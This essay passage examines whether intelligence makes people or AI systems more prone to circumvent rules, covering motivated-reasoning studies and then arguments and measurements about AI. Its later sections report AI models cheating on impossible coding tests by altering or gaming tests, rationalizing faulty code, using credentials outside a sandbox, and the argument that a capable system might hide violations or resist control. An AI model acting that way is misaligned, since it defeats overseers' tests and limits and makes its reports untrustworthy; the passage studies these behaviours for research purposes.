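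Most, but not all, of these experiments found partisan bias. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who interpreted tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. The finding that bias increases with numeracy is much less reliable. Stagnaro and colleagues' null result is more convincing than the original finding because their study used a large random sample and was preregistered. Chung and colleagues' estimates still allow for a modest effect on some topics.

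### When a prior belief looks like a motive

Even a perfect replication would not prove that people were protecting their political identity, because they might check a result more carefully whenever it seems unlikely. Suppose a numerate doctor sees a table in which 223 smokers stayed healthy and 75 fell ill, while 107 non-smokers stayed healthy and 21 fell ill. At first glance, smoking seems beneficial. The doctor knows this is unlikely, checks the proportions and finds that the smokers did worse. If the column headings were swapped, smoking would seem harmful at first glance. The doctor would see nothing odd and would miss that the smokers in this table did slightly better.

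The doctor shows the same pattern of errors as the numerate partisans but has no wish for smoking to be harmful. It is sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they have read and heard about guns as well as in what they want to be true, so comparing their answers cannot show which difference is responsible.

Expectations may have affected the original results. A participant with average political views and numeracy was 26 points more likely to be correct when the table showed that the gun ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political views expected a gun ban to fail.

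*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) reports three studies that separated the effect of political identity from the effect of prior beliefs. Participants were asked what they already believed about the facts, and the analysis held those beliefs constant. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but its effect was the same at all levels of cognitive sophistication. The influence of prior beliefs, however, grew fairly consistently with sophistication.

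One defense of Kahan's account is that the political bias persists after controlling for prior beliefs. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that something besides expectation contributes to the bias. But the effect still did not grow with numeracy, so this does not support the claim that ability increases bias. Stagnaro and colleagues also did not find that numerate people relied more on their prior beliefs, so that part of the earlier result needs confirmation too.

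Another reply is that prior beliefs may themselves come from motivated reasoning. If a clever partisan has spent twenty years accepting welcome evidence and finding fault with the rest, much of the bias will already be in their beliefs, and a study that holds those beliefs constant will miss it. This is reasonable, but an experiment lasting a few minutes can't test it.

The researchers asked participants what the table showed, not what was true, so the doctor makes a mistake by relying on background knowledge, even if it is an innocent one. Some participants may have misunderstood the question, and others may have worked out the answer but refused to give it. In three studies that used similar tables, paying some participants to report honestly what they thought the data showed reduced the partisan bias. Some of what looks like biased reasoning is therefore people saying what they would like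 to be true.

### Comparing people with an unbiased reasoner

Researchers can use a table of results to show that people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently, but not to measure how far people should change their minds. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) measured this directly. Participants (501 Americans in the first of two studies) read 16 political statements and estimated the probability that each was true. After each estimate they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be accurate two times out of three. They later estimated the probabilities again.

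Bayes' rule gives the estimate that an unbiased person should reach. A signal that is right two thirds of the time is twice as likely to be TRUE when the statement is true as when it is false. The word TRUE should therefore double the odds that a person gives to the statement, and the word FALSE should halve them:

new odds = old odds × 2 (after TRUE) or × ½ (after FALSE)

Someone who starts at 60 percent has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. After TRUE, the odds should be 3, which is 75 percent. After FALSE, they should be 0.75, which is about 43 percent. A biased partisan might go up to 85 percent on welcome news but down only to 55 percent on unwelcome news.

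Participants who did better on the cognitive reflection test ended up closer to the correct figures, and there was little evidence that they favoured their own party more. The method includes prior beliefs in the calculation. It also gives participants very little to dispute, because the evidence is a single word with a known error rate, so skill at inventing excuses would have been of little use.

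In an earlier experiment by Kahan, which Tappin and colleagues describe, participants took the cognitive reflection test and then rated how well it measured open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others had read that sceptics do. People rated the test more highly when they had read that their own side scored higher, and those with the highest scores were the most divided. This supports the idea that ability increases bias, and the task involved judging a claim instead of doing arithmetic. But someone who already thinks that climate sceptics reason badly has grounds to doubt a test on which sceptics score higher, so prior beliefs could again explain the result.

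Survey data suggest any such effect is limited. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* found surprisingly little partisan disagreement on many contentious scientific issues, and only weak evidence that reasoning ability widened it. Better reasoners were generally more likely to accept the scientific view.

### Thinking of reasons and judging them

People have to think of an excuse before they can accept it, and ability may affect these two steps differently. In a small study, Ballarini and Sloman also asked participants to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Highly numerate people were then more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation when it contradicted their beliefs. They concluded that numerate people were biased when coming up with an answer but not when evaluating reasons for it. If this holds up in larger samples,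 a clever person may miss the flaw in a convenient excuse until somebody points it out, and then recognize it more readily than most.

People can also accept an unwelcome fact and explain it away. Chung and colleagues cite Bisgaard (2019), who argues that partisans who have accepted bad news about the economy blame it on their opponents. This is closer to what people do after breaking a rule. An employee who took money from the till usually knows it is gone, but has to explain why taking it was not really theft. An experiment that scores only whether people read a table correctly will not detect this kind of rationalization.

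### Weaker moral convictions

Clever people might need fewer excuses if they cared less about morality. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports research by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates that seems to suggest they do care less. The research uses moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements rest on a few basic intuitions. Its questionnaire covers six: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

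In the first study, 463 British adults filled out the questionnaire and took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second study, which was preregistered, 857 people completed the same measures in one session. In both, people who scored higher on the reasoning tests endorsed all six foundations slightly less strongly. The researchers suggest that analytic thinking weakens gut reactions to right and wrong.

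This does not show that more intelligent people behave worse. The questionnaire measures how important people say certain values are to them, and some may rate loyalty or authority low because they think it can conflict with fairness. People who score lower on ability tests may also be readier to agree with any statement that sounds right, which would make high scorers' endorsement look weaker on every foundation. And a person can feel strongly about morality and still cheat. Researchers who measured conduct have often found that more intelligent people behave better. For example, Swedish men with higher test scores had fewer convictions and were more likely to give to charity.

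Weaker respect for authority could still matter for some rules. Someone who doesn't think a rule deserves obedience just because it is a rule may break it openly, without an excuse.

### From politics to one's own breaches

Kahan's theory gives little reason to expect ability to have the same effect on an employee padding an expense claim as on a partisan reading a crime table, although both want a particular answer. The theory applies to the few factual beliefs that have come to signal group membership, and it depends on people not suffering for their errors. A taxpayer who wrongly concludes that a scheme is legal may get a bill from the tax authority, so an able taxpayer has a reason to get the answer right. Rule-breaking is more like politics when nobody is likely to check, because a false belief then does the rule-breaker little harm and protects their good opinion of themselves.

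The two also differ in how much room they leave for argument. Anybody who can divide will eventually find the one right answer to the gun table, but there is no single right answer to whether an employer "owes" someone a few unclaimed hours. A person who argues well may find more arguments to use on that question than in any of the numeracy experiments.

Psychologists study such excuses as *moral disengagement*, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off disapproval of their own conduct. People may call theft "borrowing", say they were following orders, point to somebody who does worse, or claim that the victim deserved it. Researchers usually measure moral disengagement by asking people how much they agree with statements like these. The experiments on motivated numeracy did not measure it, so their results cannot settle whether more able people morally disengage more.

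A correlation between IQ and scores on a moral disengagement questionnaire would be hard to interpret because the questionnaire provides the excuses, and many of them are crude. An intelligent person might reject every one and still have a subtler excuse of their own. In a better test, researchers would tempt participants to break a rule, ask them to justify what they did, and have judges who didn't know their intelligence scores evaluate the justifications. The researchers would also need to have participants judge the same justifications when a stranger offered them, since a double standard distinguishes a rationalization from an honest opinion.

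Experiments on lying offer some indirect evidence. More able people lied less for selfish gain in Ruffle and Tobol's die-roll studies, but in Drouvelis and Pearce's they may have lied more when it helped a charity, which is a respectable excuse. One would expect this if more able people make better use of good excuses but are less satisfied with bad ones. However, helping a charity is also a genuine reason to lie, and it may persuade people without any self-deception.

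Greater ability could improve the excuses people think of and also raise the standard they expect an excuse to meet. Suppose people break a rule whenever their best excuse meets their standard. On a scale from 0 to 10, a less able employee might think of an excuse worth 4, need only a 3, and break the rule. A more able colleague might think of an excuse worth 7 but need an 8, and so keep the rule despite having the better excuse. If the colleague's standard were 6, the colleague would break the rule too.

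## The argument from clever people to capable AI

Several writers have used how clever people behave to predict what capable AI systems will do, and have reached opposite conclusions. In a 2025 post about monitoring its models' reasoning, OpenAI introduced the problem of badly designed rewards by noting that humans often exploit loopholes. Its examples included sharing a subscription against the terms of service, interpreting regulations in unforeseen ways and lying about a birthday to get free cake. Only the example about regulations clearly involves a loophole, and OpenAI did not say that clever people do any of these things more than others.

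In a LessWrong essay, a writer using the name A. Nobody describes three intelligent men who did terrible things: the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele, the mathematician and bomber Ted Kaczynski, and the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein, who evaded justice for decades partly through legal loopholes. The writer argues that intelligence made such men more effective at wrongdoing, and predicts that a highly capable AI system will get around any moral constraint that hinders its goal. If told to maximize shareholder value and "act ethically", the system might redefine "ethically" so that it could follow the instruction and still pursue maximum profit.

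Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed in a 2024 interview with TIME. He denied that an intelligent system will want to take control and added, "The smartest among us do not want to dominate the others."

The pessimistic argument needs four steps:

1. More intelligent people circumvent rules more.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. Capability has the same effect in an AI system as intelligence has in a person.
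4. The relation continues beyond the human range.

If all four are true, more capable AI will circumvent rules more. The opposite, optimistic argument starts from the claim that more intelligent people offend less, and concludes that capable AI will behave. Both arguments assume that capability works in machines as intelligence does in people, and that the human pattern continues beyond the human range, so it is inconsistent to accept these assumptions in one argument and reject them in the other.

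### What clever people do, and whether intelligence is the cause

Clever people commit less recorded crime, so the claim that they circumvent rules more is false for that kind of rule-breaking. Self-reported misconduct at work is almost unrelated to intelligence, and experiments on lying have mixed results. Nobody has measured whether more intelligent adults use more loopholes. The mirror argument therefore starts from a true claim, that clever people commit less theft and violence, but its supporters can't assume that clever people also use fewer loopholes.

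The essay's examples of Mengele, Kaczynski and Epstein show that intelligence does not guarantee decency, but not that it makes wrongdoing more likely, because they were chosen for being both clever and wicked. Suppose one in 10,000 people of average ability commits a notorious crime, but only one in 20,000 very able people does. A country with a million very able people would still have 50 clever criminals, even though high ability went with a lower rate of crime.

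The best way to defend the pessimistic claim is to narrow it. Oleson's high-IQ volunteers reported more offences than the comparison group, and able people may be more likely to commit frauds that require a senior job. But Oleson's sample was unusual, and able people may commit more of these frauds only because they hold more of the senior jobs.

The evidence that intelligence is a cause is stronger in the mirror argument. Intelligence was still linked with violent crime when Swedish brothers who grew up together were compared, though inherited traits may explain part of the remaining link.

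### What keeps clever people honest

If intelligence does make people more law-abiding, it probably does so indirectly, through factors such as success at school and good career prospects. A capable AI system may have no counterpart to these factors, so a claim that it does needs separate evidence for each one.

| Likely cause in people | What would have to be true of the AI system |
|---|---|
| A career to lose | It values something in the future that a breach would cost it |
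| Patience | It gives enough weight to that future when it chooses |
| Upbringing | Its training taught it to respect rules, and it still does so in new situations |
| Fear of punishment | It expects people to find out, and prefers to avoid what they would do next |

High scores in mathematics or programming are not evidence for any of these. Galloway and Pudney's model of crime shows how much can depend on them. The able teenager in the earlier example would expect to lose 7,000 kronor by stealing, but he would expect to gain 9,000 if stealing did not damage his future earnings. An AI system with no stake in its future would also expect to gain, if it wanted the goods at all, and greater ability would help it avoid the penalty.

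Even without a career, an AI system could have a future to protect. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any agent with a long-term goal has reason to keep that goal, because it will do more to achieve the goal if it continues to pursue it. A system that expected its developers to retrain it for breaking a rule might therefore obey the rule, but it would have just as much reason to hide a violation.

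Training is the closest thing an AI system has to an upbringing. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable current models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without it do not show the same agreement. If they are right, a developer who wants to know whether a system will follow rules should examine its training rather than its capability.

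*As AI Gets Smarter, It Acts More Evil*, by the writer Ted Gioia in The Honest Broker, lists eight reasons why people resist evil, from fear of jail to religious faith. Gioia argues that none of them applies to AI, so smarter machines will behave worse and human intervention will increasingly fail. This is a good objection to the mirror argument, but it does not establish the pessimistic one. People need restraints because they already have desires that lead them into trouble. A machine without such desires, such as a pocket calculator, commits no crimes even though it has no fear of jail. Gioia also lists recent headlines about chatbots behaving badly, but these can't show a trend without a comparable count of earlier systems' failures.

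Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human habits, which is one possible argument for comparing them with people. Bostrom allows that a digital copy of a person's brain might inherit the person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. A language model resembles any one person much less closely than such a copy would. It learns from millions of authors, many of whom describe conduct they would never engage in, so researchers would have to test which habits it had acquired.

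### Beyond the human range

Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster among all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. Studies of intelligence and conduct compare people within this cluster, who share an evolutionary history and most of their basic drives.

Even if AI systems belonged in the cluster, extending the trend would be risky. If 5 percent of men with average scores have a conviction for violence, the formula that Frisell and colleagues fitted to Swedish conviction data implies about one conviction per 40 million men at an IQ of 250. No study has tested anyone with an IQ that high, and such a score has little meaning because IQ ranks people against one another. The Finnish data also suggested that offending stops falling near the top of the ordinary IQ range.

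The best reply is that a relation found among humans may continue beyond the cleverest person who has lived. That is reasonable if we know why the relation holds and have grounds to think the same cause operates at higher levels. For example, chess programs usually play better when they search further ahead, and they kept improving after beating the world champion. But the evidence in that case is about how search works, and a correlation among people can't replace evidence of that kind.

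### What people infer from a clever machine

Many people find the mirror argument natural. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants to test whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In most of the studies, participants read about a hypothetical system called OmegaAI. In the five main studies, other participants read about a man called Tom. The description said that the agent's intelligence was high, low, or suddenly raised by a breakthrough, which in Tom's case was a pill.

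Across the nine studies, people expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. In one study that used the breakthrough story, perceived morality rose 0.89 points more for OmegaAI than for Tom on a seven-point scale. People therefore inferred morality from intelligence more strongly for the machine, though there is less reason to expect the two to go together in machines than in people.

Myers and Everett separate two meanings of "moral". Moral competence means knowing moral norms and predicting who will get hurt, and a clever system might reasonably be better at both. Moral motivation means wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. In three studies they measured competence and motivation separately, and told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had.

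Participants still expected motivation to rise with intelligence, though by less than competence. In one of these studies, the effect on perceived motivation was 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. An effect of 1 means that the average change was as large as the typical spread between participants' changes. Trust in OmegaAI rose by a similar amount (1.05), but trust in Tom hardly changed. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked directly what the breakthrough would change. Participants expected it to make both agents more moral and more trustworthy, and also more dangerous.

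The results on danger varied between studies, so they don't establish that people think clever machines are safe. The participants were also judging an imaginary system from a short description, and may have used its intelligence as a clue because they had little other information. The studies measure people's expectations, which could be right for many systems now in use. Myers and Everett worry that people who credit intelligence instead of safety training will keep trusting capable systems whose developers have skipped that training.

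### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a superintelligent system could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

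The reasoning is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. This sounds strange partly because calling a person "intelligent" suggests more than skill at means-end reasoning. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, notes that what we expect of intelligent humans need not hold when the word means only that skill.

Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. As Myers and Everett recount, Socrates argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, and some modern philosophers hold that moral reasons motivate any rational agent who grasps them. Bostrom replies that even if such reasons exist, an agent could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. This reply works because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. A critic could still argue that no system will plan well in human society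 without understanding moral reasons, but this would support the objection only if understanding those reasons also made the system care about them.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it needs no human data, but it also provides little evidence about which minds developers are likely to build. Almost any height can go with almost any weight, yet tall people are heavier on average. Similarly, the thesis contradicts the claim that high intelligence *must* make an agent good, or must make it bad, but intelligence and goodness could still be correlated, in either direction, in the systems that companies actually train.

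### Whether intelligence brings a will to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals, but finds this reassuring. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he adds that human reasoning comes with a wish to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive. A designed system, he argues, could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

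LeCun gives a similar explanation. Humans are a social species with hierarchies, so evolution gave some of us a drive to dominate, while orangutans live alone and don't need one. TIME's interviewer objected that people with that drive are the ones who end up in power. The objection could apply to AI too, if companies or armies preferred systems that pursued influence aggressively.

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is a more general challenge. An agent with no love of power may still see that staying in operation, or preventing changes to its goals, would help it achieve almost any goal. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which most people do without any drive to do it, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. So even if Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, a capable system could still resist control for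 practical reasons. How strong those reasons are depends on its goal. A system that wants only to finish a short task, or that puts its users' instructions above the task, has much less reason to resist.

Pinker's distinction between intelligence and wanting does not depend on human data, though the evolutionary explanation draws on what we know about primates. LeCun's remark about the smartest people is a claim about humans, which LeCun supported in the interview with examples rather than a study. The meta-analysis that found no consistent link between intelligence and Machiavellianism is better evidence for the same conclusion. But LeCun's own explanation makes this evidence less useful for predicting AI. If evolution gave people their drive to dominate separately from their intelligence, then how the two are related in humans does not show how they will be related in a machine.

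### The nearest unblocked route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described how a system could get round rules without a human-like wish to. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine and then to inventing a drug they haven't penalized. When they penalize forcing drugs on people, it plans to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

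Each ban removes one plan but leaves the goal that made the plan attractive. Suppose a tax-planning program ranks plans by the money they save. The top-ranked plan saves 100, three near-copies save 98, 97 and 95, and the best plan that respects the law's purpose saves 60. If the designers ban the top-ranked plan, the program will choose the one that saves 98. It will choose the plan that saves 60 only after they have banned all four. If a more capable program found 50 near-copies that each saved more than 60, the designers would need 51 bans.

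This will happen only if the system searches for whatever best serves its goal and there are more possible plans than the designers can check. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, they could list every move. The designers must also have left something they care about out of the goal, since otherwise the next-best plan would be acceptable to them.

Pinker objects that a system clever enough to invent drugs would also understand what its makers meant, because interpreting people's intentions is part of intelligence. It probably would, but a listener can understand what a speaker wants without giving it any weight. Ullman's son understood the request when he put the tablet on the table and kept watching.

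A different objection, from a commenter called Paul on the Arbital page, is that sensible developers won't build a system to maximize a crude goal and then patch it with bans. Paul takes the story as a reason to avoid that design, not as a forecast. Yudkowsky responded by asking whether advanced agents will inevitably end up maximizing something. That question is the main point in dispute, and no study of human intelligence can settle it.

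Yudkowsky notes that when a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to one that barely complies with the letter of the new law. But the Arbital page calls law-abiding humans a poor analogy for algorithms, and his argument doesn't depend on them. It is the best defence of the claim that capability can cause rule circumvention in a machine, because it describes how that would happen. Its weakness is that it assumes the system already has a goal that conflicts with the purpose of the rules.

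### Whether cleverer agents are more coherent

Both the nearest-unblocked argument and instrumental convergence describe an agent that pursues one goal consistently. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned this in a 2023 essay, arguing that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. Humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on Earth, change their minds and undermine their own plans.

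Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 scientists. Some of them drew up lists totalling 60 entries, which covered AI models, animals and other organisms, and well-known people and organizations. Five people ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain their behaviour. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

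These ratings were opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have underrated the coherence of clever creatures whose plans they did not understand. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

A less coherent agent can also be more effective if it is sufficiently more capable. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. If capability rises from 100 to 400 while that fraction falls from 50 to 30 percent, effectiveness rises from 50 to 120. Incoherence would probably interfere more with maintaining a deception for months than with exploiting a loophole in one step.

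Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about AI models with measurements. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. Models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer, but the effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest.

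The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that this kind of incoherence need not be reassuring. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.01, and a new one has 0.001 and 0.004. Incoherence rises from 20 to 80 percent, but the new model makes a tenth of the error. If the new model had a harmful aim, it could be far better at achieving it. A reply on the researchers' behalf agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

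Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, where they saw little risk that training had rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that when training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. A system that has learned to exploit a flawed rule would be such a case. Sohl-Dickstein's survey relied partly on judgements about people, but experiments on AI models can test the idea without human data.

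### Two accountants, and the argument from capability alone

Suppose two accountants, Anna and Bea, are equally able and know the same two schemes for using loopholes in tax law, one simple and one complicated. Anna respects the purpose of the law and uses neither. Bea cares only about the client's money. Each scheme saves the client 100,000 euros if the tax authority accepts it and costs the client 50,000 if it does not. Bea expects the simple scheme to succeed 60 percent of the time and the complicated one 20 percent of the time. On average, the simple scheme gains 40,000 euros and the complicated one loses 20,000, so Bea uses only the simple one. She and Anna would score the same on an ability test but behave differently because of their values.

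Suppose Bea becomes more capable but her values stay the same. Her drafting improves, and the schemes' chances of success rise to 80 and 50 percent. The complicated scheme now gains 25,000 euros on average, so she uses both. The expected number of successful schemes per client rises from 0.6 to 1.3. If Anna also became more capable, she would still use neither scheme, though she might get better at warning the tax authority about them.

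Greater ability therefore affects people differently depending on their values. A correlation between intelligence and conduct depends partly on how many people resemble Anna and how many resemble Bea, and the mix among AI systems could be quite different. The example is artificial because new abilities can also change what a person wants. A more capable Anna might also find schemes where the purpose of the law is unclear and her principles do not tell her what to do.

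Bea's case supports a stronger argument than the one from clever people. An agent that wants to get round a rule will succeed more often the more able it is, so a safeguard that works only because the agent is not able enough will weaken as the agent improves. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point at an event that MIT Sloan reported in 2023, when he said that AI models much smarter than us will be "very good at manipulating us". The human evidence fits this argument, since able offenders in London escaped conviction more often and able speakers told slightly more believable lies. But the argument does not depend on those findings, or on whether clever people are good or bad.

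The argument holds only if the safeguard stays the same. If defenders make evasion harder as fast as the agent improves, the agent's chance of success doesn't change. LeCun assumes defenders can keep up when he predicts that good AI systems will police bad ones. According to Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton is less hopeful. He asked an interviewer for examples of a much smarter thing controlled by a much less smart one, and the interviewer could think of none. Employees are often cleverer than their bosses, but the gap is small by comparison, and needing wages gives employees a reason to comply.

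The argument from capability does not show that a system will try to get round a rule, and a system that never tries will never succeed, however capable it is. But if it does sometimes try, greater capability can lead to many more successes. Suppose a system has a million opportunities, tries once in every 1,000 and succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts. It will succeed 10 times. If its success rate rises to 50 percent, it will succeed 500 times unless it also tries less often. To keep the number at 10, it would have to try only once in every 50,000 opportunities.

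Capability can also affect propensity. Bea began using the complicated scheme once it was likely to work, but only because she already wanted what it would bring. If nobody knows what a system wants, somebody has to measure how often it tries to get around the rules. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models exploiting flaws in their tests in increasingly sophisticated ways, which is evidence of willingness to try as well as growing skill.

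## What measurements of AI systems show

Researchers can find out how an AI system treats rules by giving it some and recording what it does. They can also run experiments that they can't run on a person, such as repeating the same task hundreds of times, changing one sentence of the instructions, or training two copies differently and comparing them. Crime researchers who compared brothers could only partly establish whether a correlation was causal, but a developer can get further by retraining a model. Such measurements don't depend on machines resembling people, but the test must resemble the situations in which people will use the system, which is hard to establish.

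A newer AI model is usually more capable than its predecessor, but its developer has also changed the training data, rewards and safety training. If the newer model breaks more or fewer rules, capability may not be the reason.

### Reward hacking and loopholes

Many tests measure *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task's stated measure in a way the designers did not intend. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions an example from 1998. A program that improved its solutions by trial and selection got a perfect score on simulated aircraft landings by producing a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero.

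Unlike a child who uses a loophole knowing what the parent wanted, this program had no representation of its designers' intent. Murthy and colleagues say that calling such a system a cheat is like calling a collapsed bridge lazy. Language models are a harder case because they can interpret instructions. In 2023 Murthy and colleagues tested how well the models of the time understood loopholes. They used 36 short stories in which someone with authority, such as a parent, boss or landlord, gives the main character an unwelcome instruction. They asked 52 American adults and eight models to invent a loophole for the character, then classified the answers without knowing which model had written them.

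People came up with a real loophole 77.4 percent of the time. GPT-3.5, the best of the models, did so 59.9 percent of the time, and three of the others mostly gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. The comparison probably understated the models' ability, because people saw three examples first while the models got only a shortened version of the instructions. Larger models were not reliably better. InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), did about as well as models with 3 and 11 billion.

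Those models are long obsolete. By 2025, Choi and colleagues had found that some models could recognize an ambiguous instruction and exploit it. But the 2023 study measured capability, not propensity, because a model that invents a loophole on request is following instructions. To measure propensity, researchers must give a model an instruction it is supposed to follow and some incentive not to follow it.

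### Coding tests that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong and colleagues created this situation with programming tasks. A model normally receives a description of what a program should do, along with automatic tests that check the result. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the description. For example, the description might specify a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. In the main experiments, the researchers instructed models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that follows these instructions will fail, so every pass shows that the model broke them. They call the share of tasks passed the cheating rate.

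Researchers altered 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software. Each task had one version with a single wrong test result and another with two contradictory tests. GPT-5, which was the best at programming of the eight models tested, cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs with a single wrong result, but on only 2.9 percent of the short problems with the same kind of change. It therefore makes little sense to give a model a single cheating rate.

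The instructions also mattered a great deal. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Task and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Software repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Software repairs, with an option to stop and call a human | 9% | 12% |

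The loosest instructions told models to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some violations may have come from confusion about which mattered more. But both models still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the researchers dropped the demand to pass the tests. Stricter wording helped less on software repairs, where it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 percent. The option to call a human made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to the two OpenAI models.

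More capable models generally cheated more often, which supports the pessimistic view. However, the newer and more capable Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Eight models are also too few to separate the effect of capability from the effects of different companies' training.

The cheating rate counts only successful attempts, so it mixes propensity with capability. Suppose two models both try to cheat on 60 percent of tasks. If the stronger one succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts and the weaker one in 50 percent, their cheating rates will be 54 and 30 percent, even though their propensity to cheat is the same. One of the study's findings suggests that capability does affect the rate. Models cheated more on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may have to understand a piece of software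 before it can take a shortcut.

Impossible tasks also remove differences in how much models need to cheat to pass. Weak pupils may cheat more at school because they can't pass honestly, but no model can pass an impossible task honestly. In ordinary work, a capable model will succeed honestly more often and have less need to cheat. Capable models could therefore break fewer rules in everyday use even if they cheat more on impossible tasks.

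In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.1's behavior resembles motivated rationalization. The model wrote code that contradicted its task but passed a faulty test, and justified the code as keeping the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. The same doubt arises about a person who misdates a form and sees no harm in it.

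### Whether models fail the same way each time

A cheating rate of 50 percent could mean that a model always cheats on half of the tasks, or that it cheats on every task half of the time. Hägele and colleagues studied this kind of difference by dividing models' errors into a consistent part and a random part. When a model repeatedly attempted the same software repairs, the attempts that took more steps than usual had less consistent results but about the same average score.

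They also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the target, but their consistent error shrank faster than their random error, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. The models seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

These results count somewhat against the fear that a capable system will consistently pursue a wrong goal. They do not show whether capable systems break more rules, because most of the errors were wrong answers or faulty code, not rule violations. Random failures can also do harm. Averaging many answers to a question reduces random error, but it doesn't help once a system has sent an email or deleted a file.

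### A more capable model with fewer violations

The clearest case of violations falling as capability rose comes from Anthropic's Claude models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. The later Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

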